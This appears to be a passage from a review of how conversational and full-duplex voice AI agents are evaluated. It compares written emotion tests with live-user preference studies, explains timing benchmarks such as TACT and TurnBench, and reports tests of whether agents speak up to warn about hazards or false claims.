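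Some of these errors may be disagreements about words, because an answer counts only if it matches the experts' label exactly, and the list includes similar labels such as annoyance, irritability and dissatisfaction. But the items with openly expressed emotions use the same list, so the labels can't easily explain why hidden emotions were harder. The scores also don't measure how well a voice agent would do, because it could hear Ruth's tone, which might reveal emotions she hides in her words.

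### Tests with live speakers

FACET's "dialogue" is one written reply to one written message, and no live user took part. Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, recruited 484 people to ask the models questions aloud. Each person read text answers from two unnamed systems and voted for the better one or declared a tie. The study collected about 7,500 votes on six systems.

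To turn the votes into a ranking, Li and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same idea as Elo ratings. The model gives each system a strength, and its chance of beating another system is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. A system with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three contests out of four. The model finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

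The researchers also ran the six systems on 20 existing benchmarks, including tests of sarcasm, humour and emotion in recorded speech. None reproduced the users' ranking. The highest Kendall correlation was 0.33, which means that the benchmark put ten of the 15 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the users and five in the opposite order. GPT-4o led on more types of task than any other system, but users preferred a cascade built around Llama 3 8B, a small language model that never received the sound of their voices.

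Together, the benchmarks explained only 30% of the variation in users' preferences. Two had a significant positive link with users' choices. One tested spoken question answering, and the other asked the model to guess the speaker's age. Every system did worse than random guessing on the age test, so its link with users' choices is unlikely to reflect a skill they valued.

Two features of the study help explain the weak results. Half of a sample of 100 spoken questions were requests for knowledge, such as "What is galaxy?", which a model can answer without detecting the speaker's mood. Li and colleagues also chose the six systems for their strong benchmark results. This excluded the models most likely to do badly on both measures, which usually lowers a correlation.

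Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, studied conversations closer to the ordinary use of a voice agent. They collected ratings from 776 ten-minute spoken conversations with seven systems. Some people chatted freely, while others had a goal or asked the agent to do something, such as book a flight. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The researchers compared these ratings with the systems' average scores on 40 benchmark tasks containing about 16,000 items.

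The correlation was 0.85, much higher than in the other two studies. Gan and colleagues call this a ceiling, because smaller selections of the same items did no better. With only seven systems, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98. The measured correlation falls to 0.72 without Ultravox, which came last on both measures. The benchmark scores also did not reflect some differences in user satisfaction. GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni had identical scores, but their satisfaction ratings averaged 4.98 and 4.21.

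The higher correlation need not contradict Li and colleagues. An average over 40 tasks is steadier than a score on a single task, and the seven systems differed widely in quality. The benchmark also included some of the work users wanted done, such as operating other software over several turns.

### A regression fitted to seven models

Gan and colleagues then used ridge regression to weight the benchmark items. This method finds weights that predict the satisfaction ratings while keeping the weights small. With 100 selected items, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction rose from about 0.85 to 0.978.

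That figure should be treated with caution, because the regression has 100 weights and at most seven ratings to fit them to. Countless sets of weights would fit seven ratings perfectly, including some that would fail on an eighth system. The usual safeguard is to test the regression on systems that were not used to fit it. Gan and colleagues left out one system at a time and fitted the weights to the other six, but they then calculated the correlation over all seven, so six of the seven predictions were for systems whose ratings had already been used in the fitting. They acknowledge that this inflates the result and say it is meant for comparing one regression with another.

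They also ran a fairer test, in which they fitted the weights to five systems and predicted which of the remaining two systems users preferred, for each of the 21 possible pairs. Predictions from the weighted items were correct 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the same 100 items without weights. The gain is about one pair in 21, and the pairs overlap, since each system appears in six of them. With randomly chosen items, weighting made the predictions worse.

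The regression is therefore a promising low-effort way to compare systems similar to the original seven, but it offers little guidance on a new kind of agent. The researchers' software did not process speech while the user was still talking, so none of the seven could show the timing of a full-duplex model. The weights cannot reflect how much people value a well-placed "mhm" if no system could produce one.

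### Why the scores diverge

One explanation is that tests and conversations call for different skills. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this by changing models instead of comparing different ones. They used several methods to improve theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want and feel, in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. One method, rewarding correct answers during training, raised Llama's score on a test about short stories from 61% to 81%.

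A hundred people then had brief conversations about a problem of their own, such as pressure at university, and ranked replies from different versions of one model. They had no consistent preference in either model family. The Llama version with the large gain came first 11% of the time and the original 19%, although their average ranks were almost identical. Participants continued each conversation from their favourite reply, so a version's weaker replies did not affect its later turns. The study could have missed small benefits, but a gain of 20 percentage points on the story test produced no obvious improvement in conversation.

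In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) also found that a model can be good at one skill and bad at another. Eleven people held 200 text conversations with chatbots, recorded their feelings and said which replies they preferred. Eleven newer models then tried to predict these judgments. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies the person would choose, but the worst at answering yes-or-no questions about how that person wanted the chatbot to behave. The models also wrote their own replies, but another model's ratings of these replies had little relation to the prediction scores.

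The skills needed in a conversation can also change as it goes on. In a voice arena run by Scale Labs, where users choose between systems, systems that lost in the early turns did so mainly because they failed to understand the audio. After the eleventh turn, weak content became the more common problem. A test that ends after one reply would mostly miss the second kind of failure.

Another explanation is that an answer key and a preference vote measure different things. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) shows that even a smaller change, asking listeners a different question, can reorder the same systems. The voice from the company Rime had a 68% chance of beating an average system when listeners judged how human the voices sounded, but a 49% chance when they judged which voice they preferred for conversation.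 Google's voice rose from 33% to 49%.

FACET used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine competitors, as its grader, which could have biased the ranking. There is no clear sign of favouritism, since Gemini graded the replies without being told which model wrote them, and its own English replies finished seventh. On a sample of comparisons, its agreement with psychologists was 0.64 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.57 for naturalness. These levels are reasonable, but the ranking could still reflect Gemini's biases. GPT-5's low place probably isn't just a quirk of this grader. In November 2025, Scale AI reported that users of its own leaderboard consistently ranked GPT-5 well below other models, although that leaderboard did not test emotional support.

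The live users mostly wanted help, although raters may prefer warmth to accuracy, which FACET's instructions encourage to some extent. When Li and colleagues read 100 explanations of votes, 31% mentioned the level of detail, 24% helpfulness, and only 11% human-likeness. Some of the people who mentioned human-likeness preferred an AI that did not pretend to be human. In the ten-minute conversations, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.78 with how well the agent helped people reach their goals, and 0.63 with how natural it seemed.

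Those users still cared about how the agents spoke. Robotic speech was the most common complaint, at 43%, while poor speech recognition accounted for 9%. GPT-4o-audio drew the most complaints about slowness but earned the highest satisfaction. People seem to notice an awkward manner and forgive it if the agent is useful. They might be less forgiving when they want company rather than help with a task.

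Part of the disagreement between the studies must be noise, since each compared so few systems. Individual measures are noisy too. The 11 models did not differ reliably on one of the emotion-recognition scores that Lubrano and colleagues used, so ranking them by it would be close to arbitrary. Even people find preferences hard to predict. When three annotators guessed which replies the original users had preferred, their accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 72%. But noise can't explain why GPT-5 lost almost every decided comparison with Kimi-K2.

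Different skills and different graders are the most convincing explanations, but these studies can't show how much each contributes, because the written tests and the conversations differed in both task and grader. A cleaner experiment would have the same people grade a model's written answers and its live conversations by the same criteria. If the rankings still differed, differences between graders could not be the reason.

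Even a test that perfectly predicted users' preferences would not measure rapport, because people can prefer an answer for being longer or more accurate without feeling any connection to the system. Rapport cannot develop in FACET's single replies. It could have developed in the ten-minute conversations, but the researchers asked about satisfaction and naturalness instead of using a rapport questionnaire. All of these studies also involved one user at a time, so they provide no evidence about whether an agent could bring Ruth back into the conversation.

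### What a written score can be used for

These comparisons offer some support for using written tests to rule out weak agents. Qwen3-235B came last on both of FACET's English rankings, and Ultravox came last on both measures in the study of spoken conversations. Two examples are too few to determine what the pass mark should be, and a pass mark at FACET's average accuracy would have excluded Kimi-K2, the model with the best replies. A sensible evaluator would choose a low pass mark and use items that resemble the agent's job.

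Written test scores are a poor basis for choosing among the models that pass. A lead of a few points did not reliably carry over to conversation. GPT-5 scored seven points higher than Kimi-K2, but its replies received much lower ratings. Similarly, if a new version of a developer's own model scores higher, that is a reason to try it with users, but not evidence that they will notice an improvement.

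A written test can also help find the cause of a failure. If an agent replies badly and misidentifies what people feel, it may need better recognition. If it recognises feelings well, as GPT-5 did compared with the other models in FACET, its developers would do better to work on how it responds.

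## Timing scored against recorded two-person conversations

Written tests don't measure response time. The simplest way to measure it is a replay test, which plays recorded or scripted speech to an agent and scores when the agent speaks. Every agent gets the same speech, which makes the results easier to compare, but the person in the recording can't react to what the agent says. Most replay tests also use conversations between only two people.

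### Takeover rate and delay

Many later tests borrow their measures from Full-Duplex-Bench, which a team led by Guan-Ting Lin released in 2025. It covers four situations:

- **Pause.** Maya says "I'd like the flight that…" and stops to think. The agent should stay silent.
- **Turn end.** Maya asks "What time does it land?" The agent should answer promptly.
- **Backchannel.** Maya is telling a long story. The agent can say "mhm" but should not take the floor.
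- **Interruption.** The agent is talking when Maya cuts in with a new question. The agent should turn to that question.

The main measure is the takeover rate, the share of recordings in which the agent takes the floor. The rate should be high at turn ends and after interruptions, and low during pauses and long stories. The test also measures the agent's delay in seconds, and a model judge rates the relevance of the agent's replies to interruptions.

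*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the published results for several systems. Kyutai's Moshi took the floor at 94% of turn ends, with a delay of 0.27 seconds, but also in 98% of the pauses in recorded speech. It was quick because it spoke whether or not the user had finished. PersonaPlex, a model built on Moshi, had a delay of only 0.07 seconds and took the floor in 66% of pauses. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime took the floor at every turn end and in only 12% of pauses, but had a delay of 1.47 seconds, so ranking the three systems by delay alone would favor the two that interrupt most.

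Two studies can also report a "takeover rate" but calculate it differently. Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026) changed the calculation for *M3-DuplexBench* because the original can count speech from before the pause or turn end as a takeover, which raises the rate and shortens the measured delay.

Version 1.5 added four kinds of speech that overlap with the agent's: interruptions by the user, short responses from the user such as "mhm", side conversations, and background voices. The test records whether the agent responds to the new speech or resumes what it was saying, and how quickly it stops. Only the interruptions call for a new reply, so an agent that stops for every sound does badly.

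An agent can also pass part of such a test for the wrong reason. In *InteractionBench*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) played short backchannels to seven systems while each answered a question. The backchannels disrupted half of GPT-Realtime's answers but only one of 30 from GPT-Live. A cascaded system got a perfect score because it does not listen while it speaks.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the recording with a simulated partner. GPT-Realtime acts as an examiner and plays, for example, a diner booking a table. The examiner asks for a table, then gives the party size, then a name and number, and repeats or rephrases each step until the agent has dealt with it. A fast version of the examiner interrupts and gives backchannels, while a slow version waits for the agent to finish. A model judge scores each change of speaker from 1 to 5.

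Performance declined as the conversations went on. Moshi scored much higher at the slow pace (3.84) than at the fast one (2.76) for keeping track of which restaurant or item the examiner meant, while GPT-Realtime scored slightly lower at the slow pace (4.12 against 4.51). GPT-Realtime may have benefited from talking to another copy of itself. The model judge's turn-taking scores had a correlation of 0.61 with those of human annotators, high enough to reveal large differences between systems but not small ones.

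### Scores for current commercial systems

In May 2026, Thinking Machines published a comparison using the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench. Its model took 0.40 seconds to reply, against 0.57 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0, both set to reason as little as possible. On version 1.5, the company's model averaged 77.8 and the best rival 54.3. The second result is more informative because an agent can shorten its delay by speaking too soon. But the company ran the comparison itself, and the average does not show which kinds of overlap its model handled well.

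The delays also depend heavily on the test. With the same minimal setting, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 0.31 seconds in Shamsaie and Modarressi's tests, 1.12 seconds in He and colleagues' tests, and 1.23 seconds in *TURNBENCH*, a benchmark by Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026). The recordings, network connections and other settings all differed. The 0.17-second difference between Thinking Machines' model and Gemini is small compared with that spread, so delays are comparable only within a single test.

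He and colleagues also tested GPT-Live, for which independent figures are rare. They streamed synthetic speech to it and measured when its replies reached the user's end of the connection. GPT-Live passed 86% of the timing items, more than any other system. It stayed silent through 23 of 30 pauses, answered on time at 29 of 30 turn ends and had a median delay of 1.21 seconds.

However, the connection added about a second and a half, which the researchers could subtract because OpenAI's server reports its own clock. With that delay subtracted, GPT-Live spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses and its score fell to 56%. The slow connection had hidden how often the model started too early. With a faster connection, the model might interrupt more.

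The instructions may partly explain this. The researchers told GPT-Live to correct the user's grammar on request, and some of what it said during pauses was unrequested corrections, such as "You don't need a comma". The researchers are independent of OpenAI, but they have a stake in the results because they work at AveraLabs, which has built a competing voice system. They did not test Thinking Machines' model or Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, and there seem to be no independent timing scores for the Qwen model yet.

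### Why a fixed window misleads

A test needs a time window to score a delay as a pass or a fail. In the test by He and colleagues, a reply at a turn end passes if it starts between 50 milliseconds before the end of the user's last word and 2.5 seconds after it. Their pause items contain 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle of a sentence, and the agent fails if it makes any sound during that silence.

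If Maya asks "Is there a later flight?" and the agent takes 1.5 seconds to answer, the reply would pass, although a silence half that long can already suggest an unwelcome answer. If she says "So if we took the later flight, then we'd…", waiting 1.5 seconds is considerate. Separate items for pauses and turn ends cover these two cases, because only the first sentence is complete. They don't cover a complete question that the speaker doesn't want answered, such as "Who books a flight for six in the morning?", or an unfinished sentence that the speaker wants help finishing, such as "The airport's called, um…"

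Human speakers can also fall outside the window. In the recordings made by Jiang and colleagues, speakers who took over smoothly began a median of 151 milliseconds before the other person had finished, so more than half of those changes of speaker would have been too early for the 50-millisecond limit. These speakers were voice actors, often in lively discussions, so other people may overlap less. Still, a rule that would reject so much ordinary human timing is hard to defend as a standard of good conversation.

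### TACT: scoring by what the speaker wants

Shamsaie and Modarressi designed their benchmark, TACT, to solve this problem. It has 9,728 episodes. Of these, 768 use synthetic speech, and the rest come from five collections of recorded conversation. Each episode includes about three minutes of earlier conversation, on average, and a profile of how the speaker usually pauses and responds. The episode ends at a decision point, such as the end of a turn or a silence within one. The test records whether the agent speaks at any time from two seconds before that point to five seconds after it.

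Annotators assign each decision point one of six intents. The examples in the table are invented. The other columns show how common each intent is, how acceptable the annotators found silence, and when people typically replied, if they did.

| Intent | Example | Share of episodes | Silence acceptable | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants an answer | "What time does it land?" | 32% | 5% | 0.4 s after the end |
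| Holds the floor | "So if we took the later one…" | 18% | 90% | 3.0 s after |
| Wants a considered answer | "Would you want to live there?" | 16% | 40% | 1.9 s after |
| Invites a brief response | "You know the café by the harbour…" | 15% | 45% | 0.2 s before |
| Gives up on the turn | "I just thought… oh, never mind." | 10% | 50% | 2.8 s after |
| Asks a rhetorical question | "Who flies at six?" | 9% | 85% | 2.6 s after |

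If two annotators think Maya wants an answer and one thinks she is holding the floor, the benchmark keeps both interpretations and gives the first more weight. It also gives some weight to a language model's prediction. The speaker's intent was ambiguous from the earlier conversation alone in 38% of episodes, and adding the speaker's profile resolved more than half of these.

For each intent, the benchmark has a reference distribution that describes when people reply and how often they don't. The score compares this with the agent's distribution using the formula

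score = 1 − ∫ *w*(*t*) [*A*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)]² d*t* ÷ ∫ *w*(*t*) d*t*

Here *H*(*t*) is the share of cases in which a person would have replied by time *t*, and *A*(*t*) is the same share for the agent. Squaring the difference makes large errors count more than small ones. The weight *w*(*t*) emphasizes the times that matter most for that intent. If an agent never replies, *A*(*t*) stays at zero, so the formula can score silence in the same way as speech.

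A simplified example uses four equally weighted one-second bins. The human figures are invented but roughly follow the benchmark's. The agent replies half a second after Maya stops, so its share is 1 in all four bins.

| Share that has replied | By 1 s | By 2 s | By 3 s | By 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, when Maya wants an answer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| People, when Maya is holding the floor | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
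| The agent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If Maya wants an answer, the differences are 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The average of their squares is about 0.004, so the agent's quick reply scores 0.996, while silence would score 0.12. If she is holding the floor, the differences are 1.00, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. The average of their squares is 0.92, so the quick reply scores 0.08, while silence would score 0.997. If the annotators were evenly split between the two intents, the quick reply would score 0.74 and silence 0.76, so such an ambiguous moment has little effect on the ranking.

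Over many episodes, an agent gets a perfect timing score only if its reply times have the same distribution as people's. An agent that answered every question after exactly 0.4 seconds would score lower for being too regular, and a perfect match would require it to ignore 5% of direct questions. Users might well prefer the regular agent. The target rates for silence come from annotators' ratings of whether silence would be acceptable, not from how often people stayed silent. For rhetorical questions, the target was 85%, but people in the recordings stayed silent 74% of the time.

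The overall score also covers the length of the agent's replies and how disruptively it overlaps with the speaker. GPT-Realtime-2 scored highest of the 11 systems at 0.47, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with more reasoning scored 0.46, too close to tell which is better. People scored 0.86. They fall short of 1 because each recording contains only one of many reasonable responses, and because individuals differ from the average. A program that never spoke scored 0.18 overall but 0.42 on pauses, where it beat seven of the 11 systems.

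Most systems replied quickly whether or not the speaker wanted an answer. People replied within a second to 78% of requests for an answer but to only 7% of rhetorical questions. Moshi replied that fast to at least 95% of both, and even the more cautious systems did so at least 62% of the time. The systems also tended to respond too late when a speaker invited a brief response. People began before the end of the turn 63% of the time, PersonaPlex 14%, and every other system less than 6%.

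To check the scores, five people judged 1,280 episodes that the researchers had set aside. TACT's rankings correlated with these judgments at 0.81, compared with 0.46 for older pass-or-fail scoring and 0.39 for delay alone. Fixed windows that took the speaker's intent into account reached 0.62, so knowing the intent accounts for a little under half of the improvement over pass-or-fail scoring. The rest comes from scoring how far a reply is from human timing instead of whether it falls inside a window.

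### A trained judge, a likelihood and a list of events

TACT needs people to label every decision point. The benchmark Talking Turns avoids this by using a judge model, trained on human telephone calls to predict whether a person would next speak, stay silent, give a backchannel, interrupt or yield. It then compares the agent's choices with these predictions. The judge can score any number of new conversations, but it may not work well on those unlike its training data. When Jiang and colleagues ran the judge on their own recordings, with a limit on false alarms, it detected 83% of turn ends but only 57% of interruptions. A judge that misses so many interruptions can score an agent too high or too low.

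*TurnNat* (Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) also uses a prediction model, but it scores how unusual a conversation's timing is. The model learned from 250 hours of natural conversation. At each moment, it divides the next two seconds into four intervals and estimates who will be speaking in each. Each of the two speakers can be speaking or silent in each interval, which makes 256 possible patterns, and the model gives each pattern a probability. The score depends on a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the pattern that followed. The penalty is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

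TurnNat averages these penalties over the two seconds before each utterance starts or ends. It then combines the average for the whole conversation with the average for the worst quarter of these moments, so that many ordinary moments do not mask one glaring mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested the TurnNat score on 1,000 pairs of clips, each made up of a natural conversation and an altered copy. In each copy, they either delayed, moved forward or removed a reply, inserted an extra turn, or added backchannels. The natural clip scored better in 88% of pairs, but in about 68% when the natural and altered clips came from different conversations. TurnNat is therefore better at detecting whether an edit has damaged a conversation than at ranking two agents that have had different conversations.

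Listeners favored the natural timing less consistently than TurnNat's scores did. On a sample of 150 pairs, individual listeners preferred it 70% of the time, and a majority of the three listeners preferred it in 78% of pairs. In the remaining fifth or so, the answer counted as correct for TurnNat was not the one most listeners chose. Some listeners may have noticed the editing instead of the timing, since moving a reply forward made the clips sound noticeably more artificial. Unusual timing is also not always bad. Templeton and colleagues found that long silences between friends marked moments of connection, but TurnNat might score those silences poorly.

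TurnBench, a more traditional benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, uses 30 hours of conversation between 106 voice actors, in which three annotators labelled the turns, pauses, interruptions and backchannels. A system has to detect when a turn has ended or an interruption has begun. The benchmark reports the system's recall (the share of real events it detects), false-alarm rate and delay. These are some of the results for turn ends.

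| System | Turn ends detected | Pauses mistaken for turn ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loudness detector | 71.8% | 63.2% | −0.12 s |
| OpenAI, silence-based detection | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI, detection that also uses meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| Voice Activity Projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s |

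Each of these columns is misleading on its own. OpenAI's silence-based detector has the best recall and a short delay, but it reacts to more than half of the pauses. Moshi has few false alarms mainly because it fell silent as the conversations went on. The best compromise was Voice Activity Projection, a research model that predicts who is about to speak, much as TurnNat's model does. Its delay, unlike those of Gemini and Moshi, does not include the time to produce a reply, because it is only a detector.

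Interruptions are harder to detect because at first they sound like backchannels. Voice Activity Projection detected 94.5% of them, with false alarms on 10.7% of backchannels and noises, but took about a second. OpenAI's silence-based detector took 0.18 seconds but had false alarms on 46% of backchannels and noises. When one person interrupted another and took the floor, the original speaker kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds. A test that rewards an agent for stopping as fast as possible therefore rewards something people rarely do, although users may want it from a machine.

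Every system tested on interruptions had more false alarms in casual conversations than in arguments, because casual conversations contain more backchannels. A developer who tested an agent only on arguments would therefore overestimate how well it would handle casual conversation. TurnBench leaves out the 14% of labels on which the annotators did not agree closely enough. Many of these involve overlapping speech that might or might not be an attempt to take a turn, which is where an agent most needs good judgement.

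### Identical words and silent cues

The same word can call for opposite reactions. If the agent is listing flights and Maya says "okay", she may mean "go on" (a backchannel) or "that's enough" (an interruption). *Same Words, Different Actions* (2026) presents ECHO, a Chinese benchmark that puts the same words into two different conversations, once as an interruption and once as a backchannel. An agent passes only if it reacts correctly to both.

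Two of the four systems tested handled more than 90% of interruptions correctly. But three of the four kept talking through fewer than 13% of backchannels, and none of those three passed more than 4% of the pairs. They mostly stopped whenever the user made a sound, which would have raised their scores on a test of interruptions alone. The two versions in each pair use the same words but different audio, and the interruptions start with extra emphasis. An agent could therefore score high by detecting the emphasis without following the conversation.

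Sound is only part of the evidence for embodied agents and agents that can see. *VideoFDB* (2026) extends replay tests to gaze, gestures, facial expressions and body movements, and covers both what an agent notices and what it displays. A speaker who looks away may be offering the other person a turn or still thinking, and a gesture can show that a turn isn't over even when the sentence is complete. None of the audio tests can detect whether an agent uses such cues.

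Agents also miss cues in the audio. When He and colleagues whispered requests to their seven systems, for example to set a reminder while a baby was asleep, only two of 35 replies were quieter than normal. Many replies had suitable content, so a transcript would not have revealed the problem.

### Whose timing is the norm?

All these tests use particular people's timing as the standard. The reference distributions in TACT come from English conversations, and TurnBench and TurnNat also use only English. Typical response offsets vary between languages, so an agent that matched the English distributions could seem slow to Japanese speakers and hasty to Danish speakers.

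Fukuda and colleagues tested models in English and Japanese. The Japanese models were worse at telling a finished turn from a pause, but each language was tested with different models, so the cause is unclear. In both languages, their benchmark counts any utterance of 0.8 seconds or less as a backchannel. This includes a curt "No, stop", so an agent that talks over it scores well.

Systems can also score differently with different speakers of the same language. In the tests by Shamsaie and Modarressi, people's scores were similar across accents, ages and genders, but the best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans. Its score also varied by 0.05 between age groups. These gaps are sizeable relative to its overall score of 0.47.

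The researchers did not report results for people with speech impairments, whom poor timing may harm most. Someone who stammers may stop for several seconds in the middle of a word, and someone recovering from a stroke may need a long time to find the right word. An agent that matched average human timing would still interrupt them. A profile of how a person usually speaks could help, but the systems made almost no use of one. The timing of all 11 systems barely changed when the researchers swapped the profiles of people with opposite habits.

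### A partner who cannot react

If an agent talks over Maya's pause in a replay test, the recorded Maya carries on regardless. A real person might stop, raise her voice or forget what she was going to say. Her next recorded line may also not fit what the agent said. If the agent asks which airport she prefers and the next line is about hotels, everything the agent does afterwards is a response to a conversation that no longer makes sense. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) identifies this kind of inconsistency as a main difficulty in testing agents over several turns.

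One remedy is to replace the agent's earlier replies with those of the person in the original recording, so that the history makes sense up to the moment being scored. Fukuda and colleagues compared this with letting the models produce their own replies and with giving them no history. The history changed the timing of some models much more than others, so a ranking based on isolated turns may not hold in a longer conversation. Substituting the replies also removes the effects of the agent's earlier mistakes, which a real user would experience.

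Another remedy is the simulated partner in version 2 of Full-Duplex-Bench, which can repeat a question or object to an interruption. Each agent then has a different conversation, so the evaluator can no longer compare agents on identical input, which is the advantage of replay tests. The partner's pacing also affects the result, as the difference between the fast and slow examiners showed.

Replay tests are therefore most useful for finding specific faults, such as answering during pauses or stopping at every "mhm", and for checking whether a new version has fixed them. They are much less useful for measuring rapport, because coordination requires both sides to adjust. If an agent cut Maya off in a real conversation, it could apologise and give her longer to think the next time, and she might come to trust it. A replay test would count the interruption against the agent, but Maya's recorded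 speech could not change in response to the apology.

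## Tests of when to speak without being asked

The replay tests of two-person conversation mostly score how an agent responds to someone who is talking to it. At the kitchen table, nobody has asked the agent for anything, so before it mentions the ten o'clock flight, it has to judge whether there is an opening, whether it has a reason to speak, and whether now is better than later.

These judgments can conflict. If Maya and Tomas both stop for breath, the agent has an opening, but a pause alone is no reason to talk about museums. If Maya is about to pay for the 6 a.m. flight, the agent has a reason to speak, perhaps a good enough one to interrupt. If Tomas has just said "you always do this", a comment about the flight is relevant and the pause may be long enough, but the same comment might help more five minutes later. A single score for speaking up would not show which judgment was wrong.

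Even people find openings hard to predict. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) showed people recordings of four-person design meetings and asked them to predict, after each utterance, who would speak next. They scored about 60% on F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual next speakers they identified. Language models that only read the transcript did better, but the best model still did worse than people at identifying whom a remark was addressed to. The human scores may be low because they come from non-native English speakers and 29 minutes of meetings. Both people and models did worst on passages where the speaker changed often, as in Maya and Tomas's conversation.

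### One changed sentence

*Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 English monologues about everyday topics, read aloud by synthetic voices in about 50 seconds each. To isolate the reason to speak, the researchers wrote ten versions of each monologue that differ in a single trigger sentence. They cut every gap between words to 0.12 seconds or less so that a model could not simply react to a pause. The speaker carries on after the trigger, except in one version with 1.5 seconds of silence.

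A model counted as taking the floor if it began a stretch of at least four words within four seconds of the trigger. The table shows how often three of the models took the floor. The examples are invented.

| Trigger | Example | Moshi | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "I bought this lamp at a market." | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| Question | "Can you tell me which bulb I need?" | 15% | 34% | 1% |
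| Request | "I'd like you to tell me which bulb I need." | 17% | 24% | 0% |
| Rhetorical question | "Who even reads the instructions?" | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Missing word | "I need the, um, what's it called…" | 8% | 22% | 0% |
| False claim | "An electrician told me rubber conducts better than copper." | 8% | 7% | 0% |
| Repetition | The previous sentence again, word for word | 10% | 14% | 1% |
| Hazard | "I'm about to open it while it's plugged in." | 10% | 16% | 0% |
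| Spoken ending | "That's all from me", then no pause | 7% | 17% | 0% |
| Silence | A neutral sentence, then 1.5 seconds of silence | 12% | 83% | 98% |

Questions and silence made PersonaPlex much more likely to speak. A false claim made no difference, and a hazard raised its rate of speaking by only six percentage points. MiniCPM-o said almost nothing until the speaker stopped.

Comparison with the neutral version makes these figures informative. Another model, Raon-SpeechChat, talked through much of the recording and spoke after 42% of hazards and 42% of neutral sentences, so the hazard figure alone would overstate its ability to warn people.

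Peng and colleagues tested whether the models had detected the problem but lacked the opportunity or permission to speak. With 1.5 seconds of silence after every trigger, Moshi spoke after 21% of false claims and hazards, compared with 12% of neutral sentences. PersonaPlex spoke about 80% of the time regardless of the sentence type. In other trials, the speaker began by asking the model to interrupt immediately if anything was wrong. PersonaPlex took the floor after 10% of false claims and 9% of neutral sentences.

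The researchers also checked whether the models came close to speaking when they stayed silent. For every 80 milliseconds of sound, Moshi and PersonaPlex produce either a word or a filler that means silence. In the two seconds after a question, the average probability of a word rose by 13 percentage points in Moshi and 7 in PersonaPlex. After a false claim, it fell slightly in both. The models do not seem to have been about to object, although this doesn't rule out that they registered the error in some other way.

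In a final experiment, the speaker stopped for ten seconds after the trigger to give the model a turn to speak. PersonaPlex now spoke in at least 98% of the false-claim and hazard trials. But only 15% of its replies to false claims corrected or questioned them, and only 7% of its replies to hazards contained a warning or a safer alternative. For Moshi, the figures were 14% and 4%. Most of the other replies continued the topic, and those to false claims often accepted the error. Both models did much better with direct questions, where a model judge rated as relevant 74% of Moshi's replies and 82% of PersonaPlex's.

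An evaluator needs to check the reply as well as its timing. PersonaPlex took the floor about twice as often when the speaker was stuck for a word as after a neutral sentence, but given ten seconds, it supplied a suitable word in only 36% of its replies.

The experiment did not include human listeners, so it can't show how often a person would have interrupted. People tend to avoid correcting each other, and many would let a false remark about rubber pass until the speaker had finished, but few would let someone open a lamp that was still plugged in. The hazard results are therefore stronger evidence of a fault than the low rate of interruptions after false claims, and the poor replies after the speaker had stopped are stronger evidence than either.

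All the tested models are open, so researchers can run them themselves. None is a leading commercial system, and some are much weaker at answering questions.

### Commercial systems and emergencies

*DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested some commercial systems more broadly, with 1,290 trials in English and Chinese. In some trials, the right response was to interrupt the user or to start speaking without a request. An agent passed if it spoke in time and earned at least half marks for what it said.

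GPT Realtime 2.1 passed 2.5% of the interruption trials when it was given a profile beforehand describing how to behave, and 1.3% when it had to infer this from the situation. Gemini 2.5 Native Audio passed 8.8% and 2.5%, respectively, and Grok Voice passed none in either condition. Yet GPT Realtime 2.1 had the highest average score of all 12 systems for the content of its interruptions, 4.12 out of 5. It usually had something suitable to say but said it too late. When agents had to start speaking without any instruction, such as in response to an alarm, the best system passed 8.8% of trials and these three passed none.

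The way developers connect to a model may explain part of this. *EgoVoice* (2026) tests spoken guidance for people doing physical tasks, and closed commercial systems scored at most 0.03 out of 1 for the timing of their interventions. These systems relied on a detector that triggers a reply when the user speaks, but people working with their hands are mostly silent. A system built this way can't warn a silent user, even if it can detect the danger. A full-duplex model doesn't need such a trigger, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues tested GPT-Live or Thinking Machines' model.

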